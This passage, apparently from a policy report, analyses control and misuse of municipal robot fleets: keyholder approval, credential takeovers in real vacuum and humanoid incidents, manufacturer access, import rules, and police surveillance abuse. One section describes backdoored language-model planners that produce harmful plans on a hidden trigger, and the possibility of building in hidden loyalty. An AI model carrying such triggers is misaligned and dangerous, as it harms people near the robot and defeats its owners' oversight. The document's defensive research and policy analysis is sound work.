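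A keyholder's order to stop the fleet should normally make robots move out of the way and wait, so that they don't block the streets. In San Francisco, an order that froze every car in its lane would have made the evening worse. The button on a robot's body would still stop that robot immediately.

### Keyholders who share a boss

The calculations so far treat each keyholder's honesty as independent of the others', which is often unrealistic. Suppose three of the five work for the police chief and would approve anything the chief told them to. If the chief is corruptible with probability 0.1, the chance of abuse under the three-of-five rule becomes

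$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.0086 \approx 0.108$$

That chance is nearly 11 per cent, more than 12 times the original figure and no better than giving the chief sole authority. If only two keyholders work for the chief, a corrupt chief needs one more keyholder, and the chance falls to about 3.5 per cent.

The town would do better to choose its keyholders from different bodies, such as the police, the council, the town auditor, the fire service and the robot workers' union. The keyholders could still share weaknesses. All five might belong to the same political party, or they might keep their keys in the same phone app, creating a risk of common-mode failure because one flaw in the app could expose every key.

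Keyholders can also become unreachable together. The 99.1 per cent figure is an average that may roughly hold on an ordinary day. In a power cut that also takes down the mobile network, the town might be unable to reach three keyholders just when it most needs an unusual order. A radio for each keyholder would help, as long as the robots could also receive the order.

### Which orders are worth the wait

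Even when everyone is reachable, approval takes time. Suppose the town asks all five keyholders at once, and each takes ten minutes on average to reply. If their reply times are independent and follow the usual model for random waits (an exponential distribution), the third reply arrives after

$$10\left(\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{3}\right) \approx 7.8 \text{ minutes}$$

on average. The first would arrive after 2 minutes and the fifth after nearly 23.

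An eight-minute delay is reasonable for arming a robot. The order should be rare, a mistake could kill someone, and the standoffs in which police have used robots tend to last much longer. In Lubbock, the police took nearly two hours. Eight minutes would be far too long during a shooting, but officers at the scene could act without waiting for a robot.

Reassigning labour robots to security should also require several people's approval. It could quadruple the town's patrol fleet within minutes, and a town rarely needs that in a hurry. A flood is an exception, because every robot that can look for stranded people is useful immediately. The keyholders could approve a flood plan months in advance, which would let one supervisor send out the cleaning robots for 24 hours, only to search for people. The permission would then expire unless three keyholders renewed it. A supervisor could still falsely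 declare a flood, but could then use the robots only for searching, and only for a day.

Fleet-wide software updates need the most protection, because an update could remove the threshold rule itself. They are also the hardest orders for keyholders to judge, because few council members or auditors can read robot software. Three of them might approve an update simply because the supplier recommended it. An independent technician should test each update on a few robots before the town installs it in stages, perhaps on 5 robots, then 50, then the rest. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to be able to log new versions of safety software for five years, which would help an investigation but wouldn't stop a bad update.

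Testing an update may take days, which is a problem when the update fixes a flaw that intruders are already using. In the meantime, any single keyholder could park the affected robots, though they would miss some patrols and leave some bins full.

Everyday orders should stay with the supervisor. Keyholders who had to approve every patrol would soon approve requests without reading them, and an ambulance crew can't wait eight minutes for three people to approve moving a robot out of the road.

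## Takeover of robots by outsiders and manufacturers

Threshold approval protects a fleet only if nobody can bypass it. An intruder with a stolen credential may be able to control robots without any keyholder's approval. The manufacturer, which writes the robots' software and often runs the servers they depend on, may be able to do the same. Several of the takeovers that researchers demonstrated in 2026 exploited the same broad mistake, in which a server checked that a user had a valid account or credential but not which robots it covered.

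### One credential for 200 robots

A common-mode failure is one fault or stolen credential that affects many robots at once because they share a design, key or server. If each of the example town's 200 robots has its own credential, and each credential has a 1 per cent chance per year of being stolen, the town loses control of two robots a year on average. If the whole fleet shares one credential with the same risk, the average is still two, but the town has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing all 200 at once. The town could also split the fleet into four groups of 50 and give each group its own credential.

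| Credentials | Average yearly loss | Chance of losing any robots | Chance of losing all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per robot | 2 robots | 87% | Practically zero |
| One per group of 50 | 2 robots | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| One for the whole fleet | 2 robots | 1% | 1% |

(The table treats each credential's safety as independent of the others'.)

Staff can stop two hijacked robots by walking up to them and pressing their stop buttons. An intruder with 200 robots could block streets all over town before staff reached more than a few. The town would also have a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a takeover, and during that time the shared credential would look safer than it was and staff would get no practice at handling a takeover.

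Even the equal averages are too kind to the shared credential, because they treat it as one object in one place. If every robot holds a copy, and each copy has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks within a year is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

and a single leak is enough to lose the fleet. The average loss rises from two robots a year to about 173.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026), a survey of 130 publications, reports that Boston Dynamics' Spot uses a separate cryptographic key for each robot, while robots from the Chinese maker Unitree have had flaws in credentials shared across a fleet. The survey relied on public information, so Spot may have unpublished weaknesses. Separate keys also offer little protection if the server that receives them doesn't check which robot each key belongs to.

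### The vacuum cleaners

In February 2026 a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to steer his robot vacuum, a DJI Romo, with a games controller. DJI's servers accepted his vacuum's credential as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he could have watched live video, listened through the microphones and compiled floor plans of strangers' homes. Azdoufal told the news site The Verge about the flaw instead of exploiting it. DJI has since fixed it, according to the OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach*.

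A similar flaw in Shark vacuums may have affected a hundred times as many machines. Each vacuum had its own digital certificate, as in the safe arrangement in the table, but that certificate could also be used to send commands to other vacuums in the same region of Amazon's cloud service. A researcher who goes by tokay0 bought two vacuums and used the first one's certificate to take control of the second, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). On models with the right hardware, he could also reach the live camera, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

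In a full day of monitoring one region, he counted more than 1.5 million vacuums by their serial numbers, and roughly 674,000 of them sent a reply associated with the command feature. That is a rough estimate of how many an intruder might have reached, and nobody has published evidence that criminals reached any.

SharkNinja, the manufacturer, was slow to fix the flaw. The researcher reported it on 1 March, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shark robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*. The company acknowledged the report that month, according to CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution*, but still had no fix when he published on 13 July, 134 days after reporting the flaw. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, dates the fix to 20 July, a week after publication. SharkNinja told the review site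 Vacuum Wars that it had "completely addressed" the problem, according to the site's *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026).

Edwin Shuttleworth, a security tester quoted by Rogerson, called the Shark flaw a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". The equivalent in the example town would be a system that correctly recognised a supervisor but then let them control every robot in every town. A vacuum can't do much harm by moving, but a library's cleaning robot with the same fault would let a stranger see inside every office it enters.

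### Humanoids and robot dogs

Unitree's robots are more worrying because they are bigger and some have hands. At a robotics conference in 2025, the security company Alias Robotics presented flaws in Unitree's humanoids. The company's *Insecure Humanoids* warns that the robots pose physical risks and could also spy by sending out data from wherever they are working. Researchers also showed that year that malicious code could spread between robots over Bluetooth. Unitree said in September 2025 that it had completed most of the fixes.

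In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published a way to take over the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's smaller humanoid. An intruder within Bluetooth range could take control of the computer that runs the robot's movement. Part of the fault was again a missing check on ownership. Unitree's cloud service would give anyone with a valid account the secret key to somebody else's robot, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026).

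Unitree added the missing check in July, before Laflamme published. On 1 September it released robot software that reportedly blocks the rest of the attack, though Laflamme has not tested it. He praised the company's security team for its quick response.

Laflamme also says that a hijacked G1 could pass the attack to the next one in range, causing a common-mode failure without a central server. If this worked in the town's depot and each hijacked robot took ten minutes to infect one more, the number infected would double every ten minutes. One returning infected robot could then spread the attack to all 200 in 80 minutes if they were parked close together. But Laflamme tested the spread on only two robots in one room, and the July fix stops the version he demonstrated.

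Spanish researchers found three serious flaws in version 5.5.0 of the controller app for Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network could open its control page without logging in, then watch its cameras, steer it or trigger its emergency stop. Another flaw could let an intruder cut off the real operator and keep them from taking back control. In its advisory on the flaws, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, wrote that "no solution has been reported at this time", as quoted by Modern Robotics & A.I.

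The Vision 60 flaws probably threaten one robot at a time rather than a fleet, because the intruder has to be on the robot's local network. For anyone in front of that robot, however, the lockout is close to the worst kind of takeover, because the operator can see that something is wrong but can't send a stop command. The robot can then be stopped only by methods that don't need the network, such as a button on its body or a permission that expires.

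None of the reports on Unitree or Ghost Robotics describes a criminal attack.

### What a count of flaws can tell a buyer

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which used data up to 16 November. Of the 1,134 flaws the group assessed, 897 could be exploited over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required someone to touch the hardware.

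The database has 255 records of flaws specific to robots. An intruder could exploit 167 of these flaws over a network without a login or any action by the owner. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127, about half, compared with 90 per cent of flaws in AI software. It judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety.

These figures overlap, and the overlap matters most to a buyer. If 127 flaws have a confirmed fix, 128 do not. Since there are only 255 in all, at least

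$$167 + 128 - 255 = 40$$

are both open to a network attack without a login and lacking a confirmed fix. The true number could be anywhere from 40 to 128. Some makers may also have fixed flaws without telling anyone.

It would be a mistake to read the database as a measure of how often intruders attack robots. That rate would be

$$\text{takeover rate} = \frac{\text{robots taken over in a year}}{\text{robots in service that year}}$$

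and a list of flaws supplies neither number. The 1 per cent in the town's example is a guess for the same reason.

The number of known flaws depends heavily on who has looked for them. Researchers test the robots they can afford, and they have more reason to report flaws to a company that pays them. Unitree paid Laflamme $6,700, so its record may look worse than that of a company whose robots nobody has examined. Reports also differ in scope. INCIBE's advisory covers three numbered flaws in one robot's app, while a single flaw in Shark's cloud service may have exposed 674,000 machines.

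Many known flaws may never lead to an attack. Radical Notion's *openrobotics Vulnerabilities*, an automated listing, shows 34 published flaws in Open Robotics products since 2020. Public attack code exists for 22 of them, but none is in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. This is mildly reassuring, but the catalogue could easily miss attacks on robots, since a cleaning company whose robot behaved oddly for a night would probably restart it and never report anything.

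Demonstrations of attacks on robots go back nearly a decade. The security firm IOActive (2026) reports finding nearly 50 flaws in more than a dozen robots in 2017. A year later it infected two SoftBank humanoid models with demonstration ransomware, malicious software that disables a machine until the owner pays. Criminals have had plenty of time to copy the idea, so the lack of well-documented cases suggests that robots have so far been poor targets. There were few robots, and an office computer usually holds more worth stealing. A town that depended on 200 robots for rubbish collection and patrols would be a better target for blackmail.

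Finding flaws is also getting easier. Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant, and Alias Robotics used its own AI system to examine Unitree's humanoids. In a test that Anthropic published in December 2026, its Claude models found 11 of 21 known software bugs without any hints. Manufacturers can use the same tools to find their own mistakes first. Whether this helps defenders more than intruders depends on how quickly manufacturers fix the flaws, and in robots, fixing flaws seems to take longer than finding them.

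### Triggers hidden in a language model

An intruder may not need a credential if they can manipulate the language model that plans a robot's actions. Gong and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers got such models to carry out unsafe actions by speaking to them. They add that dangerous movements can also originate far from the robot, in a corrupted model file or a compromised cloud service that feeds false information to an uncorrupted model.

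Researchers at Binghamton University in New York State studied the effects of tampering with a model before the robot's owner receives it. *MuTRAP* (2025) describes planners that work normally until an instruction contains a hidden trigger word, and then produce a harmful plan. The tampered planners did this at high rates in experiments with up to 20 different triggers. *How AI can hijack robots to attack users* (Van Wonderen, 2026) describes a demonstration where a researcher asked a robot to cut up an apple and added a trigger to the request, and the robot cut a replica hand instead.

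The researchers compromised their own models, so the study shows that such an attack is possible, not that anyone has used one on a working robot. The worry is still realistic because, as Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, points out, many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may use one from a third party. If the town's 50 patrol robots all run the same tampered model, they all have the trigger. The technique could also build in a hidden loyalty, a disposition to serve one person or group against the system's stated rules.

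Ordinary testing would probably miss a hidden trigger, because the robot behaves normally on every order that doesn't contain it. A tester could try all 676 possible two-letter triggers, but there are about 141 trillion possible ten-letter triggers. Trying them all at 1,000 tests a second would take nearly 4,500 years.

Checking the model's output is more practical. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a second language model to check each plan before the robot carries it out. The second model can do this without information about the trigger, because it only has to detect a harmful step, such as cutting a hand in a plan for cutting an apple.

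Some harmful plans are much harder to spot. Van Wonderen describes the researchers' example of a robot that puts somebody's lifesaving medicine in a cardboard box. This step looks harmless and would become dangerous only if a later step threw out the box. The judging model therefore has to track where things are as the plan proceeds, in a room that may contain hundreds of objects. One version of PROTEA filters the objects it considers. The researchers tested several language models as judges on harmless plans and on malicious ones whose harm was hidden to varying degrees.

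PROTEA checks the finished plan, whereas SafeGate examines the order before planning starts and could let through a trigger that might look like a typing error. But if a town got both the planner and the judge from one supplier, both could contain the same trigger. The town should get them from different companies and ideally add some fixed rules that don't involve a language model.

### The manufacturer's access

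A manufacturer can change how a robot behaves without breaking in, by sending it an update. If the robot relies on the company's servers, staff there may also be able to watch it, steer it or switch it off.

SharkNinja made the fix in its own cloud systems, so owners didn't have to install anything. This was much faster than asking hundreds of thousands of households to update their vacuums, but it also means that somebody at SharkNinja can change who controls those vacuums without any owner noticing.

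According to Sabouri's survey, some Unitree robots were found in 2025 to keep a continuous connection to the manufacturer's servers through a service called CloudSail. Sabouri calls this a "potential" backdoor, a possible way in that operators might not know about, but doesn't report that Unitree used it to control anyone's robot. Such a connection can have an innocent purpose, such as remote repair.

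In the example town, a manufacturer with this kind of access would have control of the robots but no command over them. Even if the company had no wish to misuse that control, a dismissed employee could, or a government could order the company to. According to Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026), attackers will go after credentials, cloud services and update channels. One intruder inside a manufacturer's update system could reach every customer's fleet. If the manufacturer went bankrupt and nobody paid for its servers, robots that need them might stop working.

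The town could reduce this access by running its own server and having robots accept an update only if both the manufacturer and the town had signed it. Neither could then change the software alone. But the manufacturer probably also wrote the program that checks the signatures and could have left another way in, deliberately or by accident, so an outside expert would need to inspect it. The town would also have to employ people who could run a secure server, and a small council might well run one less securely than the manufacturer.

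Buying from several manufacturers would also help. With 50 robots from each of four companies, the town would be in the middle row of the credentials table, as long as the companies' products were independent, which they often aren't. OECD's *Critical Vulnerability in Hugging Face LeRobot AI Platform Enables Remote Code Execution* (2026) reports that LeRobot, free robot software from the AI company Hugging Face, had a serious flaw that could let intruders run their own code without logging in. No fix was available in April 2026. If all four companies had built LeRobot into their products, their robots would have shared the flaw.

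### Restrictions on foreign robots

The United States now treats foreign manufacturers' access to their robots as a national security issue. Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell them there. On 28 July 2026 the FCC added foreign-produced mobile robots to its Covered List, which generally bars new models from getting that authorisation.

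The FCC acted on a finding by national security agencies, and by law it can change the list only at their direction. FCC (2026) gives two reasons. Dependence on foreign robots could let a supply problem disrupt the economy, and the robots' network connections could help foreign actors spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots".

The restriction covers robots that move on the ground, work at least partly by themselves, and have networked sensors and software. It excludes fixed factory arms, medical devices and connected vehicles, according to Cleary Trade Watch, a blog by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. Drones were already on the list. Robots from allied countries count as foreign. So do robots assembled in the United States, unless domestic parts make up more than 65 per cent of the cost of their components, a threshold that rises to 75 per cent in 2029.

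The restriction has large exemptions. Shops can keep importing and selling models that the FCC has already authorised, and owners can keep using robots they have. Purchases and use by the federal government are also exempt. A manufacturer can ask the Defense Department for conditional approval of a new model. The application must disclose the company's ownership and supply chain, and include a timetable for moving production to the United States. Such a timetable is not evidence that a robot is secure, so the policy appears to be intended partly to support American industry as well as to prevent intrusion.

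The narrower GUARD Act would stop the Defense Department from buying humanoid robots made by foreign adversaries, including China. The House of Representatives passed it on 22 July 2026 as section 163 of the annual defence bill. The Act was not yet law when Cleary Trade Watch described it that summer, because the defence bill still needed final passage. Cleary expects the Act to have limited practical effect, since other rules already restrict what the department can buy.

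The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for products wherever they are made. Manufacturers may not sell connected products with known exploitable flaws, and they must protect their products against unauthorised access and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must also send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is exploiting a flaw in their product. The Act excludes products made only for defence or national security, so it should cover the town's cleaning robots but not a robot dog built solely for an army.

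A server that fails to check who owns a robot looks like the sort of fault the European law should prevent. But manufacturers are allowed to assess most products themselves, and a manufacturer that overlooked the fault in its design could overlook it again in its assessment. The law's reporting duty may be more useful, because if the authorities published totals of the reports about robots, those totals would provide part of the attack rate that the Robotic Hacking Community's database can't.

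### Would a domestic robot be safer?

The 2026 cases show that domestic manufacture does not remove the risk. DJI and Unitree are Chinese companies, SharkNinja and Ghost Robotics are American, and all four failed to control who could use their robots. Ghost Robotics is the better American example because it builds its robots in Philadelphia, while SharkNinja's vacuums may come from factories abroad.

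The Chinese companies also fixed their flaws at least as well as the American ones. Unitree closed the hole in its cloud service before the researcher published, SharkNinja fixed its flaw a week after publication, and INCIBE knew of no fix for the Vision 60. Four cases are far too few to show that Chinese robots are safer, especially since they depend on which robots researchers happened to examine. Spot's separate keys count in favour of its American manufacturer, but any company could adopt the same design.

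Domestic manufacture does change which government can give the manufacturer orders. Researchers can find an accidental flaw, and the company can fix it. But a company that sends a harmful update on its government's orders is using access it is supposed to have, and no inspection of today's software can reveal what next year's update will contain. The European law offers little protection against such updates, so the American restriction addresses a real gap.

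The restriction may do little for a single town. Suppose ordinary flaws give its fleet a 0.8 per cent chance each year of a complete takeover, and a foreign government's pressure on the manufacturer adds 0.2 percentage points. Switching to a domestic manufacturer would cut the total from about 1 per cent to 0.8. If the domestic company's products were a quarter more likely to have a serious flaw, the benefit would disappear.

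A national government has good reason to care more about a robot's country of origin than any single council would. Intruders who exploit accidental flaws will probably hit different towns at different times, but a hostile government could wait for a crisis and order the manufacturer to disable every fleet on the same day. Neighbouring towns could not then lend one another robots, and repair staff would be busy everywhere. This risk is also a reason to worry about the models already on sale, which the FCC's restriction does not cover.

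A domestic manufacturer remains within reach of the country's own government, which could demand the same access to the town's robots.

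## Misuse by authorised users: surveillance, harassment and exclusion

An authorised user is a person or body with a legitimate right to give a robot fleet some orders, such as a guard, a police department or the company that owns the robots. A police officer who wants to spy on a former partner, for example, can use the credential the department issued instead of stealing one. Much of the evidence on how authorised users misuse surveillance comes from fixed number-plate cameras, which are available to far more police officers than patrol robots are.

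### What a patrol robot collects

Besides its cameras and number-plate reader, the K5 has four microphones and a detector for nearby phones, according to Knightscope's brochure *K5*. Dallas Innovates' *Safe & Secure* reports that the detector works within 100 metres and can identify a device's type, carrier and MAC address, a number assigned to its network hardware. A Knightscope slideshow described how to track individuals by that number, according to *What the Watchbot Sees*. Such tracking is harder now because many newer phones broadcast temporary, random addresses.

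The alerts that Knightscope staff can check for clients include face recognition, for example when a robot recognises someone the client has banned, although the brochure doesn't list this feature. In Huntington Park, police told the council that the robot could detect faces, licence plates and phones, which police could compare with a "blacklist". MuckRock's *Huntington Park's new “RoboCop” stores pedestrians' faces, scans license plates* reports that the police records contained no criteria for putting anyone on the blacklist.

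Sources conflict on whether security robots record sound. Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot* describes the K5 as recording video but not audio, while the City of Hayward's *Security robot comes to downtown Hayward* lists audio recording among its robot's features. Whether a robot records audio may depend on the model or the customer's settings.

Knightscope's *Data Privacy Policy* (2024) sets different storage periods for different records.

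| Record | How long Knightscope keeps it |
|---|---|
| Raw video on the robot | Up to 30 days |
| Video clips linked to alerts | The life of the contract |
| Audit logs with customer metadata | At least a year |

Under a three-year contract like Huntington Park's, a clip from the first week could be kept about 36 times as long as ordinary video. Police there could also download data for their own use, and deleting the robot's copy does not delete theirs.

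According to Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Knightscope K5 security robot*, emergency dispatchers or assigned officers can monitor a police robot live, while Knightscope's own analysts can monitor robots around the clock for private clients.

Under the New York Police Department's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), an operator at the scene steers the robot dog and receives live video and sound, but the department records neither and doesn't use face recognition.

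Moving around lets a robot collect much more than a fixed device with the same sensors. If a phone detector has a range *r* and travels in a straight line at speed *v* for a time *t*, it covers an area of

$$A = \pi r^2 + 2rvt$$

A fixed detector with a range of 100 metres covers about 0.03 square kilometres. The same detector on a K5 at top speed would cover about 1 square kilometre in an hour, roughly 32 times as much, although walls would block some signals. A robot can also read the number plates of parked cars that never pass a fixed reader. Isaacs and colleagues warn that such records could reveal where people worship or get medical treatment.

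### Following one person

The Institute for Justice, an American public interest law firm that is suing cities over licence plate readers, has found dozens of cases in which police officers allegedly used the readers to track partners, former partners or strangers who attracted them. According to its *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, nearly all of the officers faced criminal charges and lost their jobs.

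Police in Shively, Kentucky, arrested an officer over 2,048 searches of the Flock camera system for two vehicles registered to his child's mother. He gave a drug investigation as the reason, though she was not a suspect in one. KSL's *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system* reports that 241 of the searches, about 12 a day, took place between 17 April and 6 May, while she had a protection order against him.

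A deputy in Florida allegedly used a plate reader to find a woman he had met at work, then pulled her over. In Illinois, a police chief resigned after allegedly tracking his ex-wife and telling other officers to do the same. A department's chain of command can therefore spread this kind of abuse instead of stopping it.

A supervisor in the example town could send a patrol robot past a former partner's house every evening, or have it wait outside with its lights flashing. This would be harder to detect than a misused plate search, which contains the victim's plate number. A patrol order might contain only a street name, so an auditor who read it would have no reason to suspect that it was aimed at anyone.

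There seems to be no documented case of an officer using a ground robot to stalk someone. This is only weakly reassuring, because few officers have had access to such robots.

### Data collected for something else

404 Media reports that Salem deployed its garage robots to deter trespassing, but that they also recorded number plates, photographed cars that broke parking rules and shared data with the police. This is a mild example, and many drivers would probably expect it. But an employer or a jealous spouse could use the same plate records to see when somebody came and went.

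More serious examples come from other systems. Common Dreams describes a database of more than 100 alleged abuses of fixed licence plate readers, including their use to track abortion patients.

During the pandemic, automated patrol robots enforced Covid rules in China, according to Newsweek's *‘RoboCops' Deployed in Chinese Cities*. Some checked people's temperatures and whether they were wearing masks. Police in Tunisia used robots to enforce a curfew. The best argument for these robots was that they kept officers away from infected people, and the main objection was that authorities might keep them and use them for other purposes.

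In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou, China, misused phone software meant for infection control. They changed the health codes of more than 1,300 bank customers to red, which restricted their movements as if they were infection risks. Many of the customers had been trying to protest about frozen savings, and the city later punished five officials. The case did not involve robots, but a robot checking codes at a station entrance would have turned these customers away like anyone else with a red code.

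### Moving homeless people on

In 2017 the San Francisco SPCA, an animal charity, leased a K5 to patrol the car park and pavements around its shelter. Staff had complained about break-ins, discarded needles and tents nearby. After the charity reported fewer tents and break-ins, many people concluded that it was using the robot to drive away homeless people. The charity replied it wanted to protect its staff and visitors. Opponents knocked the robot over and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors.

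Both accounts of the robot could be true, because a machine that repeatedly patrols the pavement where people sleep may drive them away even if its owner didn't intend that. A K5 circling a 500-metre block at top speed would pass the same tent about every six minutes, or more than 80 times in a ten-hour night, even with breaks for charging. Although no single pass looks like harassment, that many would keep most people awake, whereas a fixed camera can film a tent all night without disturbing anyone's sleep.

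San Francisco ordered the charity to keep the robot off the pavement because it had no permit, and threatened fines of up to $1,000 a day. The charity ended the trial in December. The permit rule worked, but it governed the use of pavements, not the treatment of homeless people. The robot could have carried on with a permit, and wouldn't have needed one if it had stayed inside the car park.

### Protests and unions

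EFF, the digital rights group, found that more than 50 American agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with protests through one company's licence plate readers over ten months. Some searches targeted known activist groups. EFF also found that Delaware's state police ran nine searches in March 2025 in connection with Direct Action Everywhere, an animal-rights organisation. Police may have a good reason to look for one car after an assault at a protest, but searching for an organisation's members because they are activists is much harder to justify.

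Plate readers miss protesters who walk or take the bus. A robot with a phone detector could move with the march and detect some of their phones. Police may also combine the robot's data with other sources. 404 Media's *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters* describes a sales webinar in which Flock, a plate-reader company, showed how to view feeds from its readers, drones and other cameras on one screen during a protest.

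New York's policy prohibits using the robot dogs to control crowds or investigate political activity. This is a good rule, but a later police commissioner could change it.

There appears to be no recorded case of a patrol robot watching union organisers. The closest evidence is a set of job advertisements from 2020, in which Amazon sought analysts whose work would include monitoring "labor organizing threats". Amazon withdrew the advertisements and called them a mistake. American labour law generally prohibits employers from spying on union activity, but if a security robot passes the break room every half-hour anyway, workers would struggle to prove that it was there to watch a meeting. They might stop meeting there even if nobody looked at the video.

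### New York's robot dog

New York's police leased their first Boston Dynamics robot dog, which they call Digidog, in 2020 and used it three times in 2021. Critics objected to its cost and the threat to civil liberties, and some saw it as a sign of aggressive policing in poor neighbourhoods. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called such machines "surveillance ground drones". Mayor Bill de Blasio's office called the robot "creepy" and "alienating", and the police gave it up in April 2021.

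De Blasio's successor, Eric Adams, brought robot dogs back in April 2023 for dangerous jobs such as hostage standoffs. "A few loud people were opposed to it and we took a step back," he said (Matthews, 2023, *Eric Adams hails arrival of robot police dog called ‘creepy’*). Ileana Mendez-Penate of Communities United for Police Reform replied that the police were buying "fancy tech" while short-staffed agencies left New Yorkers without food stamps.

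New York City had used robot dogs only five times by May 2024, including one use by the fire department after a parking garage collapsed, which is far from mass surveillance. But the critics were right that the public didn't know what the machines could do. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024) found that the new robots could make three-dimensional laser maps, detect gases, take thermal readings and move objects. The police department's published policy mentioned Digidog but left out these abilities.

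New York City's POST Act of 2020 requires the police to publish a policy at least 90 days before they use a new surveillance technology, and then to consider public comments. The police avoided writing a separate policy for Digidog by listing it under their policy for cameras. City inspectors objected in 2022 and again in 2024. The police had already rejected more than 93 per cent of the inspectors' recommendations on the Act, according to Tech Policy Press' *New York City's Techno-Authoritarian Mayor Unveils New Police Robots*.

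The inspectors got a separate policy only after the city amended the law in 2025. The policy appeared in February 2026, about five years after the first robot dog entered service, and also covers two other robot models. It is much more informative than the old one, but it seems to let lower-ranking officers approve use. The December 2023 policy let only the Chief of Department, the highest-ranking uniformed officer, authorise Digidog, whereas now a supervisor in one of two specialist units decides.

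### Do robots keep police honest?

Supporters argue that a robot can record everything it does, whereas a guard may forget an incident or lie about it. Robots could also reduce confrontations. In Chula Vista, California, police send flying drones to emergency calls, and the operators closed nearly a quarter of those calls without sending an officer, according to Isaacs and colleagues. In one case, the operator saw that a man's reported gun was a lighter and alerted the officers who were on their way.

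These benefits are real, and patrol robots on the ground might provide some of them, though more slowly. A robot could also apply a traffic rule to every driver alike, without the bias that studies have found in officers' decisions, although people would still decide which neighbourhoods it patrolled.

How well robots record their own conduct depends on who controls the recordings. Knightscope's long-lasting clips come from alerts, which are usually about what people around the robot do. If a K5 blocks a resident's path for no reason, the video may be deleted after 30 days unless somebody saves it. Only the robot's owner, the police and Knightscope have access to it, and any of them might prefer not to keep it.

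New York's police robot dogs keep no video. This protects bystanders' privacy, but someone injured by a robot dog couldn't obtain its footage. The police log the time, place, purpose, operator and authorising officer of each deployment, which would at least show who was responsible.

The example town could get most of both benefits by storing records of the robots' orders and movements separately from images of the public. It could keep the records for several years and delete the images after a few days unless somebody complained. The town's auditor, rather than the police, should have the power to preserve the images.

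### Logs, audits and deletion

A supervisor who misuses a robot may try to erase the evidence. To make this detectable, the log can attach a code to each entry, calculated from the entry itself and the code before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here *e* is the entry, *h* is its code and *H* is a function that produces a completely different code if anyone changes even one letter. If a supervisor deletes Tuesday's order, the codes after it no longer match. An administrator could recalculate them all, so the auditor should receive a copy of the latest code every day.

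A log can contain false entries even if nobody has altered it. The Kentucky officer entered a false reason, and an officer in Indianapolis allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. Someone therefore has to check the entries against real cases.

If an auditor checks a random 1 per cent of searches and can recognise every improper one, the chance of catching someone who made *n* improper searches is

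$$1 - 0.99^n$$

Random checks are practically certain to catch the Kentucky officer, who made 2,048 searches. They have about a 25 per cent chance of catching an Arkansas officer who searched for his ex-girlfriend's plates 28 times in ten days. If the auditor recognises only one improper search in ten, the chances fall to 87 per cent for the Kentucky officer and 3 per cent for the Arkansas officer. Random checks will therefore catch obsessive users but miss most people who look somebody up once or twice, and a stalker may not need to search more often than that.

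Internal audits have a poor record of detecting misuse, though it seems to be improving. The Institute for Justice found that internal investigations first uncovered only a few of its cases, and most came to light after victims complained. Several of the more recent cases began with an audit. In Kentucky, the plate-reader company's new AI auditing tool flagged the searches on 24 August 2026, more than three months after the last one, and the officer was in custody the next day.

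Outsiders have caught misuse that police departments missed. Two people looked up their own licence plates on a website that collects published search logs and found nearly 180 searches allegedly made by a Milwaukee officer, who then resigned. Reporters found other cases in public data. EFF used search logs to show that more than 80 agencies had used stereotyped language about Romani people in their searches, often without mentioning a suspected crime. Publishing logs can warn real suspects that police are looking for them, so a town might delay publication by a few months.

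The town would need to audit patrol orders as well as searches. Its software could flag any address that one supervisor's robots visited much more often than neighbouring houses, unless an incident explained the visits.

Short retention periods limit how far back a stalker can look, but they would have done little to stop the Kentucky officer, who was checking about 12 times a day.

### Votes and bans

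Some American cities require their elected council to approve surveillance equipment before an agency can use it. New York's law is weaker, since the police must listen to comments but can then go ahead. San Francisco began requiring approval in 2019 and also banned its agencies from using face recognition. In March 2024 its voters loosened the law to let police use a new surveillance technology for a year before submitting a policy on it. By then the city may have paid for the equipment and officers may rely on it, which makes it harder to refuse approval.

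The European Union goes further on one technology. Since February 2025 its AI Act has prohibited police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions:

- searching for particular victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, or for missing people
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in certain serious crimes

National law must also allow the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it first. In an emergency, the police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. Using a robot to compare every passing face with a general blacklist would almost certainly break these rules.

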